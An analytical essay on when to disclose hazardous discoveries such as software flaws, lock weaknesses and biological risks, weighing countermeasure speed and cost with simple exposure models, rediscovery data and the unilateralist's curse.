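# How the cost and speed of a solution affect how open to be about a hazardous problem

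## Hazardous information, countermeasures and degrees of openness

Someone may discover a flaw in a widely used program, a way around a common lock, or a change that would make a virus more dangerous. Attackers could use the finding to cause harm, and defenders could use it to develop a countermeasure, such as a software patch, a vaccine, a changed lock, a rule for screening orders, or an agreement not to build something. The discoverer must decide how much to say, to whom and when. A simple rule is to publish if the fix is quick and cheap, and otherwise to keep quiet. This makes a good deal of sense, but a fix can be quick to invent and slow to reach the people who need it, or cheap for the firm that makes it and expensive for the people who have to install it. Attackers also differ widely in how much they would learn from a publication.

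In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. Falsehoods also do harm, but correcting them poses no dilemma. The definition covers even blackmail and plot spoilers. The type relevant to disclosure is what Bostrom calls enemy hazard, in which an enemy or potential enemy grows stronger by obtaining information.

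The argument here covers only whether publishing makes people safer from deliberate harm, as does *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020). Open science also brings economic growth, faster discovery, better scrutiny of research spending and ties between scientists across borders. These benefits also matter when deciding whether to publish, and they can outweigh a loss of security.

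### What a disclosure contains

A disclosure can reveal that a problem exists, how it works, or how to exploit it, but it need not reveal all three. For example, a notice that reveals only that a certain make of lock can be opened without its key gives a tenant enough information to change the lock. A burglar who reads it learns which doors to try, but not how to open them.

Bostrom's categories follow roughly the same lines. A data hazard lies in specifics, such as a blueprint, and an idea hazard lies in a general idea, which may be all that a well-prepared developer needs. An attention hazard arises when someone merely points to a potent possibility, even one already in the open literature, because this shortens an adversary's search through countless ways to do harm. So the bare news that a problem exists can be hazardous. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues,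 2018) gives two historical cases. Japan took the public renunciation of biological weapons in the Geneva protocols as a sign that the Western powers thought such weapons useful, and developed its own. Al-Qaeda began a bioterror programme after hearing American concern about bioterrorism.

Who can misuse published research depends on how much detail it includes. In *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, a study of AI-made audio, video and text, Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019) point out that ready-to-run software helps people who have almost no skill or too little motive to build it themselves, while training data or model files help people with some skill. They also note that saying little in public about possible misuse limits attention hazards, but telephone companies and online platforms may build no defences until the public is worried.

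Bostrom warns that trying to hide an idea carries its own risk, because an adversary who notices the attempt may infer that the idea is valuable. His example from publishing is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

### Content, audience and date

Between full secrecy and full publication, openness can vary in at least three ways: what the discoverer discloses, to whom, and when. Ovadya and Whittlestone set out these choices for machine learning. A research group can release anything from a working system to a paper that describes the concept. It can publish to everyone, judge requests one by one, or share within a trusted community. It can release the work immediately, on a date fixed in advance, or after an event such as another group's replication, or it can review the decision every couple of months.

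A discoverer can choose a different degree of openness on each line, and most useful arrangements combine different degrees. Coordinated disclosure, the usual practice for software flaws, gives the full content to the party able to fix the problem and delays telling the public. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes a case that used all three lines. Microsoft researchers found that AI could redesign proteins in ways that screening at DNA-synthesis companies might miss. They kept the finding confidential while the companies received improved screening, then set up tiered access to the data and methods. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a four-level ladder for AI safety studies. At one level, researchers announce immediately that they are withholding something and why, then release it once the risk has fallen or a mitigation exists.

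These middle positions take effort and can fail. Restricted access means giving hazardous details only to vetted recipients who need them, so it depends on good vetting. Ovadya and Whittlestone found researchers vetting requests for their models by ad hoc web searches. They also describe a composition problem, in which two papers that look harmless separately can be dangerous together, so a review of either one alone would approve it.

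### The stages of a countermeasure

Somebody has to devise, test, produce and distribute a countermeasure, and then the people at risk have to adopt it. Time to protection covers all of these stages, from the day defenders learn of the problem to the day those people are protected. A countermeasure is often fast at one stage but not at the next.

Vaccines can take far longer to test and manufacture than to design. Scientists at Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled the design of their COVID-19 vaccine on 13 January 2020, two days after the Chinese authorities shared the virus's genome, according to the review *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines*. The first volunteer received a dose 63 days later. The American government's crash programme aimed to deliver 300 million doses by January 2021, a year after the design. Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine won emergency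 authorisation 326 days after the release of the genome. By then there had been more than 70 million confirmed infections, according to PDA Letter, a trade magazine for drug manufacturing. An instant design would have brought these dates forward by a couple of days at most.

The 2026 outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a rare cause of Ebola, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo shows in more detail how long each stage takes. It bears only on timing, because nobody had a dangerous finding to hide. *100 Days into the Bundibugyo response* (2026), from CEPI, the coalition that funds much of the vaccine work, reports that the Serum Institute of India made doses for trials within two weeks of receiving the materials. Oxford's vaccine reached its first volunteer within 12 weeks. On day 100 of the international emergency, the trial that would show whether such vaccines prevent disease was still being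 prepared. AP's *First vaccine designed to protect against a rare virus that causes Ebola* (2026) reports that Oxford's candidate entered efficacy testing on 30 November, nearly 200 days into the emergency, when the outbreak had infected more than 12,000 people. The World Health Organization expects results in early 2027, according to allAfrica's *Two New Candidate Vaccines to Join Ebola Trial As Treatment Research Advances*.

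Testing was the slow stage in Congo, and some of the earlier delay had little to do with science. CEPI reports that laboratories had the reagents and survivors' blood samples but lacked the cross-border agreements to move them. The last stages may also be slow. As testing began, Doctors Without Borders was already asking for enough vaccine at a price near the cost of manufacture, and CEPI lists open questions about whether communities will accept the vaccines and who will be liable.

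Cost is also divided among the stages, and it affects speed. The traditional route to a vaccine can cost up to $500 million, most of it spent on stages other than design. Extra funding can shorten development by letting stages overlap. CEPI, for example, paid for manufacture "at risk", before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. It also warned in August that later trials would be delayed without new funds. A researcher who decides to publish because they hear that a vaccine takes two days to design has considered only one of the five stages.

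### Who gains from a disclosure

A timetable for the countermeasure, however complete, doesn't show how much attackers and defenders would each learn from publication, which is the other half of the problem. Shevlane and Dafoe, whose framework is the fullest account of this, ask whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, by independent discovery or from one another, and whether they could apply it. Attackers may not read the research, or may lack the equipment and know-how needed to use it. Defensive knowledge can also help attackers, since knowing how a detector is designed helps them evade it.

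A third way attackers might get the knowledge anyway is from another research group's publication. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately exclude this possibility, because if every group expects a rival to publish next month, they will all publish. The two want researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make. This is a sound way to write a field's norms, but it is weaker advice for a single researcher who knows that a rival will not cooperate, which Ovadya and Whittlestone call the defector problem.

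Weak actors cannot use a finding, and very strong ones would have made it themselves, so publication most helps the actors in between, who can use the finding but could not have made it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Goldilocks zone" and draw it as a hump-shaped curve. A crude formula gives the same shape. If *p* is the chance that an actor who has the finding could apply it, and *q* is the chance that the actor would obtain it without the publication, then publication raises the actor's chance of being able to do the harm by *p* × (1 − *q*). The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic.

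| Attacker | Can apply it (*p*) | Would get it anyway (*q*) | Added by publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Trained specialist | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| State laboratory | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.095 |

The zone changes with what is disclosed. A finished tool raises the novice's *p* and extends the zone downwards. If only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made the discovery, *q* falls towards zero even for the state laboratory, and the zone extends upwards. A paper, its code and its trained model may therefore each call for a different decision.

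The number of attackers also matters. With a thousand hostile novices and ten hostile specialists, publication in the example newly equips about fifty novices and five specialists. Lewis and colleagues reach the same conclusion without the arithmetic. They argue that defenders can share an easily made discovery widely when the likely attackers are few and sophisticated, but that publicising even an easy discovery is risky when they are many and unskilled, because it removes an obstacle that most of them would not have overcome alone. The formula leaves out how much harm each attacker could do, and including it may reverse the ranking.

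Defenders face the same two questions and three more: how many additional people will work on a solution once they hear of the problem, whether an effective solution exists, and how hard it is to spread. The existence of a solution depends on whether the weakness is superficial or built into the system, and on whether an attack can overwhelm any defence. A solution is easier to spread if one party can impose it centrally, as the owner of a website can, than if a large population has to replace hardware or, as with voices faked by AI, change social habits.

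A very poor answer to any one of these questions can cancel good answers to the rest. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of nuclear engineering in the 1960s. The design of a uranium centrifuge would have been new to many governments, and some could have used it, but it would not have helped anyone build a better bunker. Publishing that kind of knowledge more widely increases the threat and adds almost no protection.

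### Why two fields have opposite norms

Jeff Kaufman, who had moved from software engineering to biosecurity about a year earlier, wrote in *Biosecurity Culture, Computer Security Culture* (2023) that much of what is good conduct in computer security would be bad conduct in biosecurity. Computer security people try to break every new system, publish tools that find flaws automatically, and explain in detail how they found flaws themselves, perhaps after giving the vendor 90 days to fix them. Biosecurity people discourage one another from looking for vulnerabilities and keep quiet about the ones they find.

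Kaufman attributes most of the difference to "what happens once a vulnerability is known". In computing, a company is responsible for the product and can repair it, programmers can avoid repeating the mistake, and users have fairly cheap ways to protect themselves. In biology, there is no vendor, a specific fix can take years, a general one may be impossible, and protection in the meantime could be enormously expensive.

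This is one practitioner's impression, without data, but Shevlane and Dafoe explain the openness of computer security in much the same way. They say that programmers can often write a patch within weeks, and automatic updates then deliver it to users. They also describe a researcher with a computer security background who followed that field's norms in 2003 and published a weakness in master-keyed locks. Locksmiths, whose customers would have to replace the hardware by hand, accused him of irresponsibility.

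"Years" overstates the time needed for some vaccines after 2020 and understates it for others; there was still no HIV vaccine when Shevlane and Dafoe wrote. Kaufman also points out that an older tradition within biology is more open than computer security even though its countermeasures are slow, which the speed of the fix cannot explain. That tradition developed when the main threats were natural, so publishing did not help an attacker. A slow countermeasure is a reason to tell every laboratory at once about a natural outbreak, but a reason for caution when a hostile reader could act before the vaccine is ready. The scientists who argued over the H5N1 influenza papers were considering both threats.

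## How the time a countermeasure takes changes the case for publishing

A small model can quantify that caution, though its figures are invented and only illustrate how the quantities trade off. Suppose someone finds a problem that attackers do not yet know about. If the discoverer tells the defenders privately, protection arrives after *t* days. If the discoverer publishes everything, more people may work on a solution and protection may arrive sooner, but attackers know of the problem from the first day. On time alone, the better choice is the one with the shorter expected exposure period, which is the number of days on which attackers know of the problem and the people at risk have no protection.

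### Counting exposed days

After publication, the exposure period is the whole time to protection. After a private warning it is usually shorter, but attackers can still find the problem by their own work. Let *r* be the chance that they do so on any given day, if they have not done so already. The chance that they know by day *s* is then 1 − e^(−*rs*). Each day adds that chance to the expected exposure, and adding up the days until protection arrives gives:

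expected exposed days = *t* − (1 − e^(−*rt*)) / *r*

When *rt* is small, the expected exposure is roughly *rt*²/2, so doubling the length of a private repair roughly quadruples it. Attackers have twice as long to find the problem and, if they find it, twice as long on average to use it before the repair is finished.

| Situation | *r* per day | Days to protection, private | Exposed days, private | Exposed days, published |
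|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw, prompt private repair | 0.002 | 90 | 7.6 | 20 |
| Software flaw, slow private repair | 0.002 | 300 | 74 | 20 |
| Slow countermeasure, private work starts now | 0.0002 | 1,800 | 288 | 1,200 |
| Slow countermeasure, secrecy stops the work | 0.0002 | 7,300 | 3,461 | 1,200 |

With *r* at 0.002, attackers would need 500 days on average to find the software flaw. If the firm repairs it privately in 90 days, the expected exposure is 7.6 days, compared with 20 days if publication leads to a repair in 20 days, so private repair is better. If the private repair takes 300 days, the expected exposure grows to 74 days and publication is better. The expected exposure is the same either way when the private repair takes about 148 days. These repair times are fixed in the model, though a firm may work faster if it expects someone to publish.

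Publication is better only if an open repair would take less time than the period of exposure under a private one. An open repair would have to take less than 7.6 days to beat a 90-day private repair, which is nearly 12 times as fast, and less than 74 days to beat a 300-day one, which is about four times as fast. So for a given *r*, the longer the private repair takes, the less publication has to speed it up to be worthwhile. This goes against the simple rule that a quick fix favours publishing and a slow one favours silence.

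### Why a slow solution counts both ways

The slow countermeasure in the table could be a new vaccine for a virus that attackers are unlikely to think of on their own. Developing it privately takes 1,800 days, about five years, and leaves people exposed for 288 days. Publishing shortens development to 1,200 days but leaves people exposed throughout. Publishing would be better only if it brought protection within 288 days, and if the slow stages are trials and manufacture, more readers will not speed them up nearly that much.

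This is the usual argument for keeping quiet about a problem with a slow solution, and it holds only if somebody is building the solution. In the last row of the table, secrecy keeps anyone who could build a vaccine from learning that one is needed, so protection takes 20 years. Attackers then have a 77 per cent chance of finding the problem before protection arrives, and the expected exposure is 3,461 days, nearly three times as long as after publication.

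A slow solution is thus a reason to withhold the details and also a reason to start work early. Whether to publish also depends on whether work can start without publication. In the example, private work could start more than five years late and still leave fewer exposed days than publishing now. A discoverer who can get the right laboratory and a funder to begin within a year or two should do that. One who has tried for years and persuaded nobody may do better to publish at least the existence of the problem.

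Lewis and colleagues describe a case in which secrecy probably hindered work on a countermeasure. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently did not neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence, and the journal agreed because nobody had yet developed an antitoxin. But few groups could develop one without the sequence or the bacteria. Other laboratories also needed samples to test the existing antitoxins, and when they received them, their results contradicted the original findings on how different the toxin was and on whether those antitoxins failed. The length of any delay is unknown, and Lewis and colleagues say only that secrecy would likely have affected the development of a treatment.

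They also report the opposite complaint about a 2001 study in which an altered mousepox virus killed vaccinated mice. Some experts thought publishing it helped biosecurity, because it showed that a vaccine alone might not be enough against smallpox and prompted work on drugs. Others thought it only endangered people. In the model's terms, they disagree partly about whether the drug work would have started without the paper.

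### Changing the assumptions

The model counts every exposed day as equally harmful, but a day of exposure probably does more damage after publication, when many more attackers know of the problem, than when one group has found it alone. In the row with the 300-day repair, publication leads to 20 exposed days and secrecy to 74, so publication loses its advantage if a day of public exposure is more than 3.7 times as harmful as a day of private exposure. In the last row, where secrecy leads to 20 years of neglect, publication loses its advantage at a ratio of only 2.9. This weakens the case for full publication, even where secrecy has stopped all work, but not the case for telling defenders privately, which is still better than both.

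Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* cites measurements by Browne and colleagues of how attacks on software grow after a flaw is disclosed. They found that break-ins are fairly rare while only a description of the flaw is available, and increase dramatically once someone releases a tool that exploits it. They also found that the total number of attacks rises roughly as the square root of the time since disclosure. If so, half of the attacks in a 20-day exposure period come in the first five days, and finishing the repair a few days sooner prevents a smaller share of the attacks than the share of days it saves.

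Attackers may also need time to prepare, which helps the case for publishing. Suppose they need 15 days to turn knowledge of the software flaw into an attack, however they learn of it. The exposure after publication then falls from 20 days to 5, and the exposure under the 90-day private repair falls from 7.6 days to 5.4, which is just enough to make publishing the better choice. With the slow vaccine, three years of preparation would reduce the exposure from 1,200 days to 105 with publication, and from 288 days to 47 with private work. Private work is still better, but by two months instead of two and a half years. The benefit disappears if the publication removes the need for preparation, for example by including a working tool.

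Detection can also shorten the time when only attackers know about a flaw. Rescorla points out that attackers who use a secret flaw will eventually use it against a monitored system, and defenders will then learn of it. Some observers he cites estimate that a flaw is leaked or disclosed about a month after discovery, on average. An attacker who saves a flaw for a few valuable targets can keep it secret much longer, and defenders couldn't expect an early warning from someone planning a single attack with a biological weapon.

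When the solution is very fast, the choice between publishing and warning privately matters less. If publication brings protection within two days, a private warning can prevent at most two days of exposure, so the discoverer can reasonably choose whichever is simpler. Publishing when the fix is quick is a sound rule here because a mistake does little harm. But the total time to protection, including adoption, has to be short, and even one day of exposure has to be tolerable.

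Users cannot install a patch in secret, and attackers can study it to find the flaw it fixes. Suppose installation takes 60 days after either kind of repair. The prompt private repair in the table then leaves users exposed for 67.6 days, and publication leaves them exposed for 80. Private repair is still better by about 12 days, but getting users to install the patch two weeks sooner would reduce exposure by more than that. Some threats, such as influenza, could also arise naturally. People are at risk from these from the first day under either choice, and the formula does not include that risk.

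### How often others find the same flaw

Since a patch alerts attackers, there is a case for not telling even the defenders. Rescorla made this case in 2004. If a researcher reports a flaw to the vendor, the patch starts a round of public attacks on everyone who has not installed it, at a cost *C*<sub>pub</sub>. If the researcher says nothing, no harm follows unless someone else finds the flaw. Let *p*<sub>r</sub> be the chance that a hostile person finds it. That person exploits it privately, at a cost *C*<sub>priv</sub>, until the defenders notice, and then the public attacks follow as before. Reporting the flaw therefore lowers the expected cost only if:

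*p*<sub>r</sub> × (*C*<sub>priv</sub> + *C*<sub>pub</sub>) > *C*<sub>pub</sub>

If private attacks do a quarter as much damage as public ones, reporting a flaw reduces the expected damage only when the chance of rediscovery exceeds 80 per cent. Rescorla assumes that everyone who rediscovers a flaw is hostile, which makes reporting look better than it is.

To estimate that chance, he treated the flaws in a program as a pool from which finders draw at random. The faster they deplete the pool, the more likely it is that two people will find the same flaw. He used 1,391 flaws from a public database and found that, on the reading most favourable to reporting, finders take about two and a half years to find half of the flaws. The data were also compatible with no depletion at all, in which case rediscovery would be extremely rare. Even if someone will eventually find every flaw, silence has some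 value because it postpones the harm. Rescorla applied annual discount rates of 3 and 12 per cent, which reduced the expected cost of silence to 89 and 66 per cent of the full amount. On those figures, reporting is worthwhile only if private attacks account for more than 11 or 34 per cent of the total cost.

Rescorla acknowledges that the weak point in his argument is the assumption that finders come across flaws at random. If they tend to find flaws in the same order, someone else will soon find a flaw that one finder keeps quiet about. In 2005 Ozment, in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, searched Microsoft's security bulletins for flaws credited to more than one finder. He then confirmed, from published reports or by writing to the finders, that they had worked independently. Of the 182 flaws from 2002 to 2004 with a credited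 finder, 14 (7.7 per cent) had two or three independent finders. Three people reported one flaw within about two months. Ozment plausibly suggests that finders use similar tools, that the parts of a program that matter most for security may be small, and that once somebody describes a new type of flaw, many people look for other examples.

Ozment thought the true rate was higher, because he could count only reports that arrived while Microsoft was making a patch, which usually took less than three months, and the company may not have credited everyone. His result refutes the idea that rediscovery is negligible, but it does not show that reporting flaws lowers total harm. The 7.7 per cent rate is far below the 80 per cent in the example above, and nobody knows how many of the other flaws someone would have found in later years.

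*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) covered a larger set of 2,679 records of mostly serious flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. A second party had also reported 12.7 per cent of them. The share was 10.8 per cent for Chrome, 14 for Firefox, 21.9 for Android and 3.5 for OpenSSL. More than 60 per cent of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report.

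The same year, Ablon and Bogart of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, studied 207 flaws from a private collection that they thought resembled a government's arsenal. Herr and colleagues report that outsiders had found 5.76 per cent of these within a year and under 1 per cent within 90 days. According to a RAND press release quoted by the security company Flashpoint, the average time between private discovery and public disclosure was 6.9 years.

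The table below applies the model to these rates. The last column is a rough estimate based on straight lines between the reported points. For the RAND flaws, it is an upper limit.

| Flaws | Found again within three months | Found again within a year | Exposed days in a 90-day private repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's private collection | under 1% | 5.76% | under 1 |
| Chrome | 9.5% | 10.2% | about 6 |
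| Android | 20.2% | 21.9% | about 12 |
| Model with *r* = 0.002 | 16.5% | 52% | 7.6 |

In all three collections, a 90-day private repair leaves less exposure than publication followed by a 20-day repair. The figures also show that *r* is not constant. In Chrome and Android, rediscoveries come quickly and then almost stop, probably because some flaws are easy to find and the rest are very hard. The first weeks of a private repair are therefore more dangerous than the model predicts, and later months add less new danger. A flaw may also suddenly become easier to find. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for about two years before two teams found it within days of each other.

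None of these studies observed attackers. Herr and colleagues counted reports, and a criminal who finds a flaw does not report it. Honest finders have little reason to report a flaw once there is a patch, so the count stops when the patch appears. Some records were also incomplete. OpenSSL's list, for example, credits only one of the two teams that found Heartbleed. Because of these gaps, the rates understate how often different people find the same flaw. Other errors push the rates up. Researchers watch where their colleagues find flaws and look in the same places, so their discoveries are not fully independent. In the first version of the Chrome data, many of the apparent rediscoveries were duplicates generated by Google's testing system or repeated reports by one person. Herr and colleagues removed them, and the rate fell by about three percentage points.

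Much of the difference between the two 2017 studies probably comes from what they measured. Herr and colleagues measured how often any two parties report the same flaw, while RAND measured how often the public finds flaws that a skilled private group already knows about. A government deciding whether to keep a flaw secret might prefer RAND's comparison, but RAND's data are secret and accurate dates were available for only about 127 of the flaws. More serious flaws seem harder to find. Bugcrowd, a firm that runs reward programmes for finding flaws, told Herr and colleagues that more than one finder had reported 16.9 per cent of the flaws in the most serious class and 28.1 per cent in the next.

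*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) measures the chance of rediscovery as an indicator of how difficult a flaw in Chromium or Firefox is to find. It concludes that finding and patching flaws makes it harder for attackers to discover new ones, which counts against Rescorla's suggestion that the pool of flaws may hardly shrink. A theoretical paper, *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, models a game between vendors, users and a hacker. It finds that disclosing flaws can be the best policy only when searching for unknown ones costs the hacker little, which corresponds to a high *r* in the exposure model.

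Rescorla's argument is valid but depends on rediscovery being rare throughout the software's life. RAND's average of 6.9 years gives that assumption some support, though only for the kind of flaw that a skilled private group collects. The counts by Ozment and by Herr and colleagues stop when a patch appears, so they cannot test it. If the choice is only between a private warning and immediate publication, the evidence favours a private warning of a few months for most serious software flaws. All the rates up to 2017 come from searches by people and conventional testing tools, before AI made discovery faster. These rates also do not apply to biology, where fewer people search and they look for different things.

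### Not knowing how long the repair will take

A discoverer rarely knows the time to protection, *t*, in advance. Suppose a private repair is equally likely to take 30 or 150 days. The average is 90 days, but the expected exposure is 10.6 days, compared with 7.6 for a repair that takes exactly 90. Exposure grows faster than the length of the repair, so the quick repair leaves less than one exposed day and the slow one leaves more than 20. This uncertainty makes private repair worse than its average length suggests. A discoverer who asks the vendor for a single best estimate will usually underestimate the exposure.

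Lewis and colleagues argue that uncertainty about how hazardous a finding is should usually favor caution, because underestimating a hazard has larger consequences than overestimating it. They add that information that clarifies the hazard is very valuable. It often arrives after the discovery, when another laboratory repeats the test or the vendor learns how many products have the flaw.

A discoverer who keeps a problem secret can still publish after learning more, but nobody can take back a publication. Suppose that a private repair will take either 30 or 300 days, with equal chances, and that publishing leads to a repair in 20 days. With *r* at 0.002, publishing now leaves 20 exposed days, while keeping quiet until the repair is finished leaves 37.6 on average. Waiting 30 days and publishing only if the repair is still unfinished leaves an average of 10.9, because by then the discoverer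 knows whether the repair will take 300 days. This is the reasoning behind giving a vendor a fixed protected period, apart from any pressure the deadline puts on the vendor.

Rediscovery reduces the value of waiting. In this example, waiting 30 days stops being worthwhile if attackers would need less than about 34 days on average to find the flaw themselves. Leaks have the same effect and become more likely as more people share the secret. In the slow vaccine example, a one-in-a-thousand daily chance of a leak would raise the expected exposure of private work from 288 days to 1,063, close to the 1,200 after publication. Leaks also happen to organisations that are good at keeping secrets. Herr and colleagues mention the Shadow Brokers, who released hacking tools from the US National Security Agency, including one that made the WannaCry computer worm possible.

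Secrecy is not perfectly reversible either. According to Lewis and colleagues, a late attempt at secrecy may be worse than none, because hostile readers can learn from the public argument over it which approaches experts fear. Waiting is therefore most valuable when the discoverer starts quietly, before giving a conference talk or submitting to a journal, and sets a date to reconsider. Without such a date, a temporary delay can turn into the 20 years of neglect shown in the first table.

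### Several groups with the same finding

So far we have assumed that a single discoverer decides whether to publish. If several groups hold the same finding, any one of them can publish it, so it stays secret only if they all withhold it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) studies situations in which each of several agents can take a step that affects everyone, and all of them want only the common good. If each acts on its own judgement, they will take the step more often than is best. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

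Ordinary errors of estimation can lead one group to publish when it should not. In the earlier example of a software flaw with a 90-day private repair, publishing is better only if it brings protection within 7.6 days. Suppose five groups estimate how long an open repair would take and get 5, 12, 18, 25 and 40 days. The average is 20, which is correct, and four of the five groups rightly keep quiet. The group that estimated 5 days publishes, so the group most optimistic about the solution decides for everyone. If each group independently has a 20 per cent chance of making such a mistake, the chance that at least one publishes is 20 per cent with one group, 67 per cent with five and 89 per cent with ten.

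Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which would discourage an agent from acting alone in such a situation, and they consider three models for applying it. The simplest way to apply it to disclosure would be for the groups to compare estimates before any of them publishes. In the example, the optimistic group should doubt its own estimate once it sees the other four. Comparing estimates is harder when the groups do not know of one another, which is common when all of them are keeping secrets.

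Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares the problem with the winner's curse in auctions, where the winner may have paid too much because every other bidder valued the item less. A sensible bidder allows for this and bids lower. Similarly, a group considering publication can ask what it would mean if others had the finding and had all decided against publishing. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticises the common view that the curse is an inherent flaw of collective action that affects all agents. The criticism is right in theory, since agents who correct for their own errors are much less exposed to the curse. It is less reassuring in practice, because the correction requires a good guess at how many other groups there are and how often they make mistakes.

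Another objection is that unilateral action has often turned out well. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the principle of conformity does not clearly pass a test against historical experience. This objection deserves serious attention when countermeasures are slow. If secrecy has stopped all work and four out of five groups are too timid to say so, the fifth may benefit everyone by speaking out. The curse concerns errors of judgement among groups with a shared goal. It does not establish that the cautious majority is right, and groups from one profession may all be wrong in the same direction.

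The number of groups that have found a problem is also evidence about attackers, because a problem that several friendly groups found independently is probably not very hard to find. In Herr and colleagues' data, 10.8 per cent of Chrome flaws had a second finder, but about 20 per cent of those had a third. For Firefox, the corresponding figures were 14 and about 30 per cent. A group that learns of other finders should therefore trust its optimism less and also raise its estimate of *r*. If *r* in the software example were 0.01 instead of 0.002, the longest private repair worth waiting for would fall from about 148 days to 71.

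## How the cost of a countermeasure changes the case for publishing

The exposure model includes the time a repair takes but not its cost. Two 90-day repairs leave people exposed for the same length of time, even if one costs a few dollars and the other requires changing every lock in a city. Cost matters because people weigh it against the harm they expect, and it can be sensible to live with a danger if the harm is smaller than the cost of removing it.

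A countermeasure has a one-time development cost, a cost for each person or site that applies it, and continuing drawbacks such as lost convenience, false alarms or delay. Most of the cost of a software patch is in development, since another copy is almost free. A new lock can cost far more to install than to design. If it costs $200,000 to develop and $50 a door to fit, fitting ten million doors costs $500 million.

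Publication may reduce the cost of devising a countermeasure, because more people work on it, but it does little to reduce the cost of deploying one, such as the price of ten million new locks. A discoverer who hears that a fix is cheap should therefore ask whether it is cheap to devise or cheap to deploy.

### When publication turns a tolerated risk into a bill

In an invented example, a flaw will do 10 units of expected harm if it stays obscure and 200 if someone publishes it, and repairing every site costs 100. While the flaw is obscure, the owners do best to leave it alone and accept the expected harm of 10. After publication, they do best to repair every site for 100, because doing nothing would lead to an expected harm of 200. Publication therefore leaves them 90 worse off, however quickly they can make the repair.

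If *h* is the expected harm while the flaw is obscure, *H* the expected harm after publication and *c* the cost of repair, then publication adds:

min(*H*, *c*) − min(*h*, *c*)

| Cost of repair | Cheapest course while obscure | Cheapest course after publication | Added by publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Repair (5) | Repair (5) | 0 |
| 50 | Tolerate (10) | Repair (50) | 40 |
| 100 | Tolerate (10) | Repair (100) | 90 |
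| 300 | Tolerate (10) | Tolerate (200) | 190 |

When the repair costs 5, the owners should make it whether or not the problem is published, so publication doesn't add to their repair costs. As the repair gets more expensive, publication does more damage, up to a repair cost of 200. Above that, the owners skip the repair and suffer the extra harm. The rule of publishing when the fix is quick and cheap is right about cheap fixes, but publishing may not be worthwhile if the fix is expensive, even when it is quick.

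Publication is never the better choice in this table, because the table is based on the assumption that the owners already know about the flaw. If they don't, they bear a harm of 10 even when a repair would cost only 5, and publication saves them 5. A private warning would save them the same amount with less risk. When the repair costs 100, not knowing makes no difference to them, since they would have tolerated the flaw anyway.

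### How safe is it to tolerate the risk?

The harm from an obscure flaw is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. A burglar who uses a little-known method may leave no sign of how he got in, so the owner blames a careless employee and nobody counts the break-in as harm from the flaw. If the true harm is 120 rather than 10, the owners should repair their locks whether or not anyone publishes, but because the flaw was kept quiet, they wrongly think they needn't.

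Someone else may also publish the flaw later. Let *q* be the chance of that, and suppose for simplicity that it would happen before the obscure flaw has done much harm. Silence then saves 90 × (1 − *q*) on average, which is 63 if *q* is 30 per cent but only 9 if *q* is 90 per cent. In the second case, the owners will almost certainly have to pay for the repair anyway, only later.

An average can hide the few sites where a repair is worthwhile. Suppose the 10 units of harm fall on a hundred sites, each of which would pay 1 for a repair. Two of them hold something valuable and face an expected harm of 3 each, while the other 98 share the remaining 4. If all the owners knew, only those two would repair, and the total loss would be 6, with 2 spent on repairs and 4 in harm to the other sites. Under silence the loss is 10, because the two owners don't know they should repair. Publication makes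 a repair worthwhile for everyone, at a total cost of 100. The best option here is to warn the two owners privately, if the discoverer can find them and they keep the secret.

Repair costs can also fall, because owners eventually replace most equipment and a safer model may cost only a little more than an ordinary one. Fixing a flaw might cost 100 today but add only 5 to the price of a replacement. Buyers have to know about the flaw to choose the safer model, so if it stays secret for long, they may miss several chances to remove the danger at little expense.

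The people who pay for a repair may not be the people it protects. A landlord buys the locks but the tenants suffer the burglaries, and a software vendor may likewise bear little of the loss from its own flaws. If a repair costs 5 units and the flaw causes 10 units of harm, of which the landlord bears only 1, a landlord who knows about the flaw will leave it unrepaired and the tenants will bear the other 9. Calling the risk "tolerated" is then misleading, because the tenants never agreed to it.

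### Master-keyed locks

The dispute over master-keyed locks bears on most of these doubts. In a master-keyed building, each tenant's key opens one door and the caretaker's key opens all of them. Blaze (2003), in *Master-Keyed Lock Vulnerability*, warned that in most such systems a person with the key to one lock could make a key to the whole building, with little skill and without leaving evidence. He found no simple and completely effective remedy except replacing the system with one that had no master key.

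Devising a remedy cost almost nothing, since lock designs that resisted the attack already existed, though they were not in wide commercial use and did not suit every door. The expense came from fitting them and from doing without a master key. Blaze suggested that smaller sites could keep their keys in a locked cabinet, which is cheap but slows down a caretaker who needs to open twenty doors. Dividing a building into several separate systems would limit the damage from one attack without preventing it. He also mentioned locks whose blank keys are supposed to be hard to buy, but warned that this protection might be illusory. In an earlier record of the research in *Cryptology and Physical Security*, Blaze (2002) promised countermeasures that gave only "limited protection under certain circumstances".

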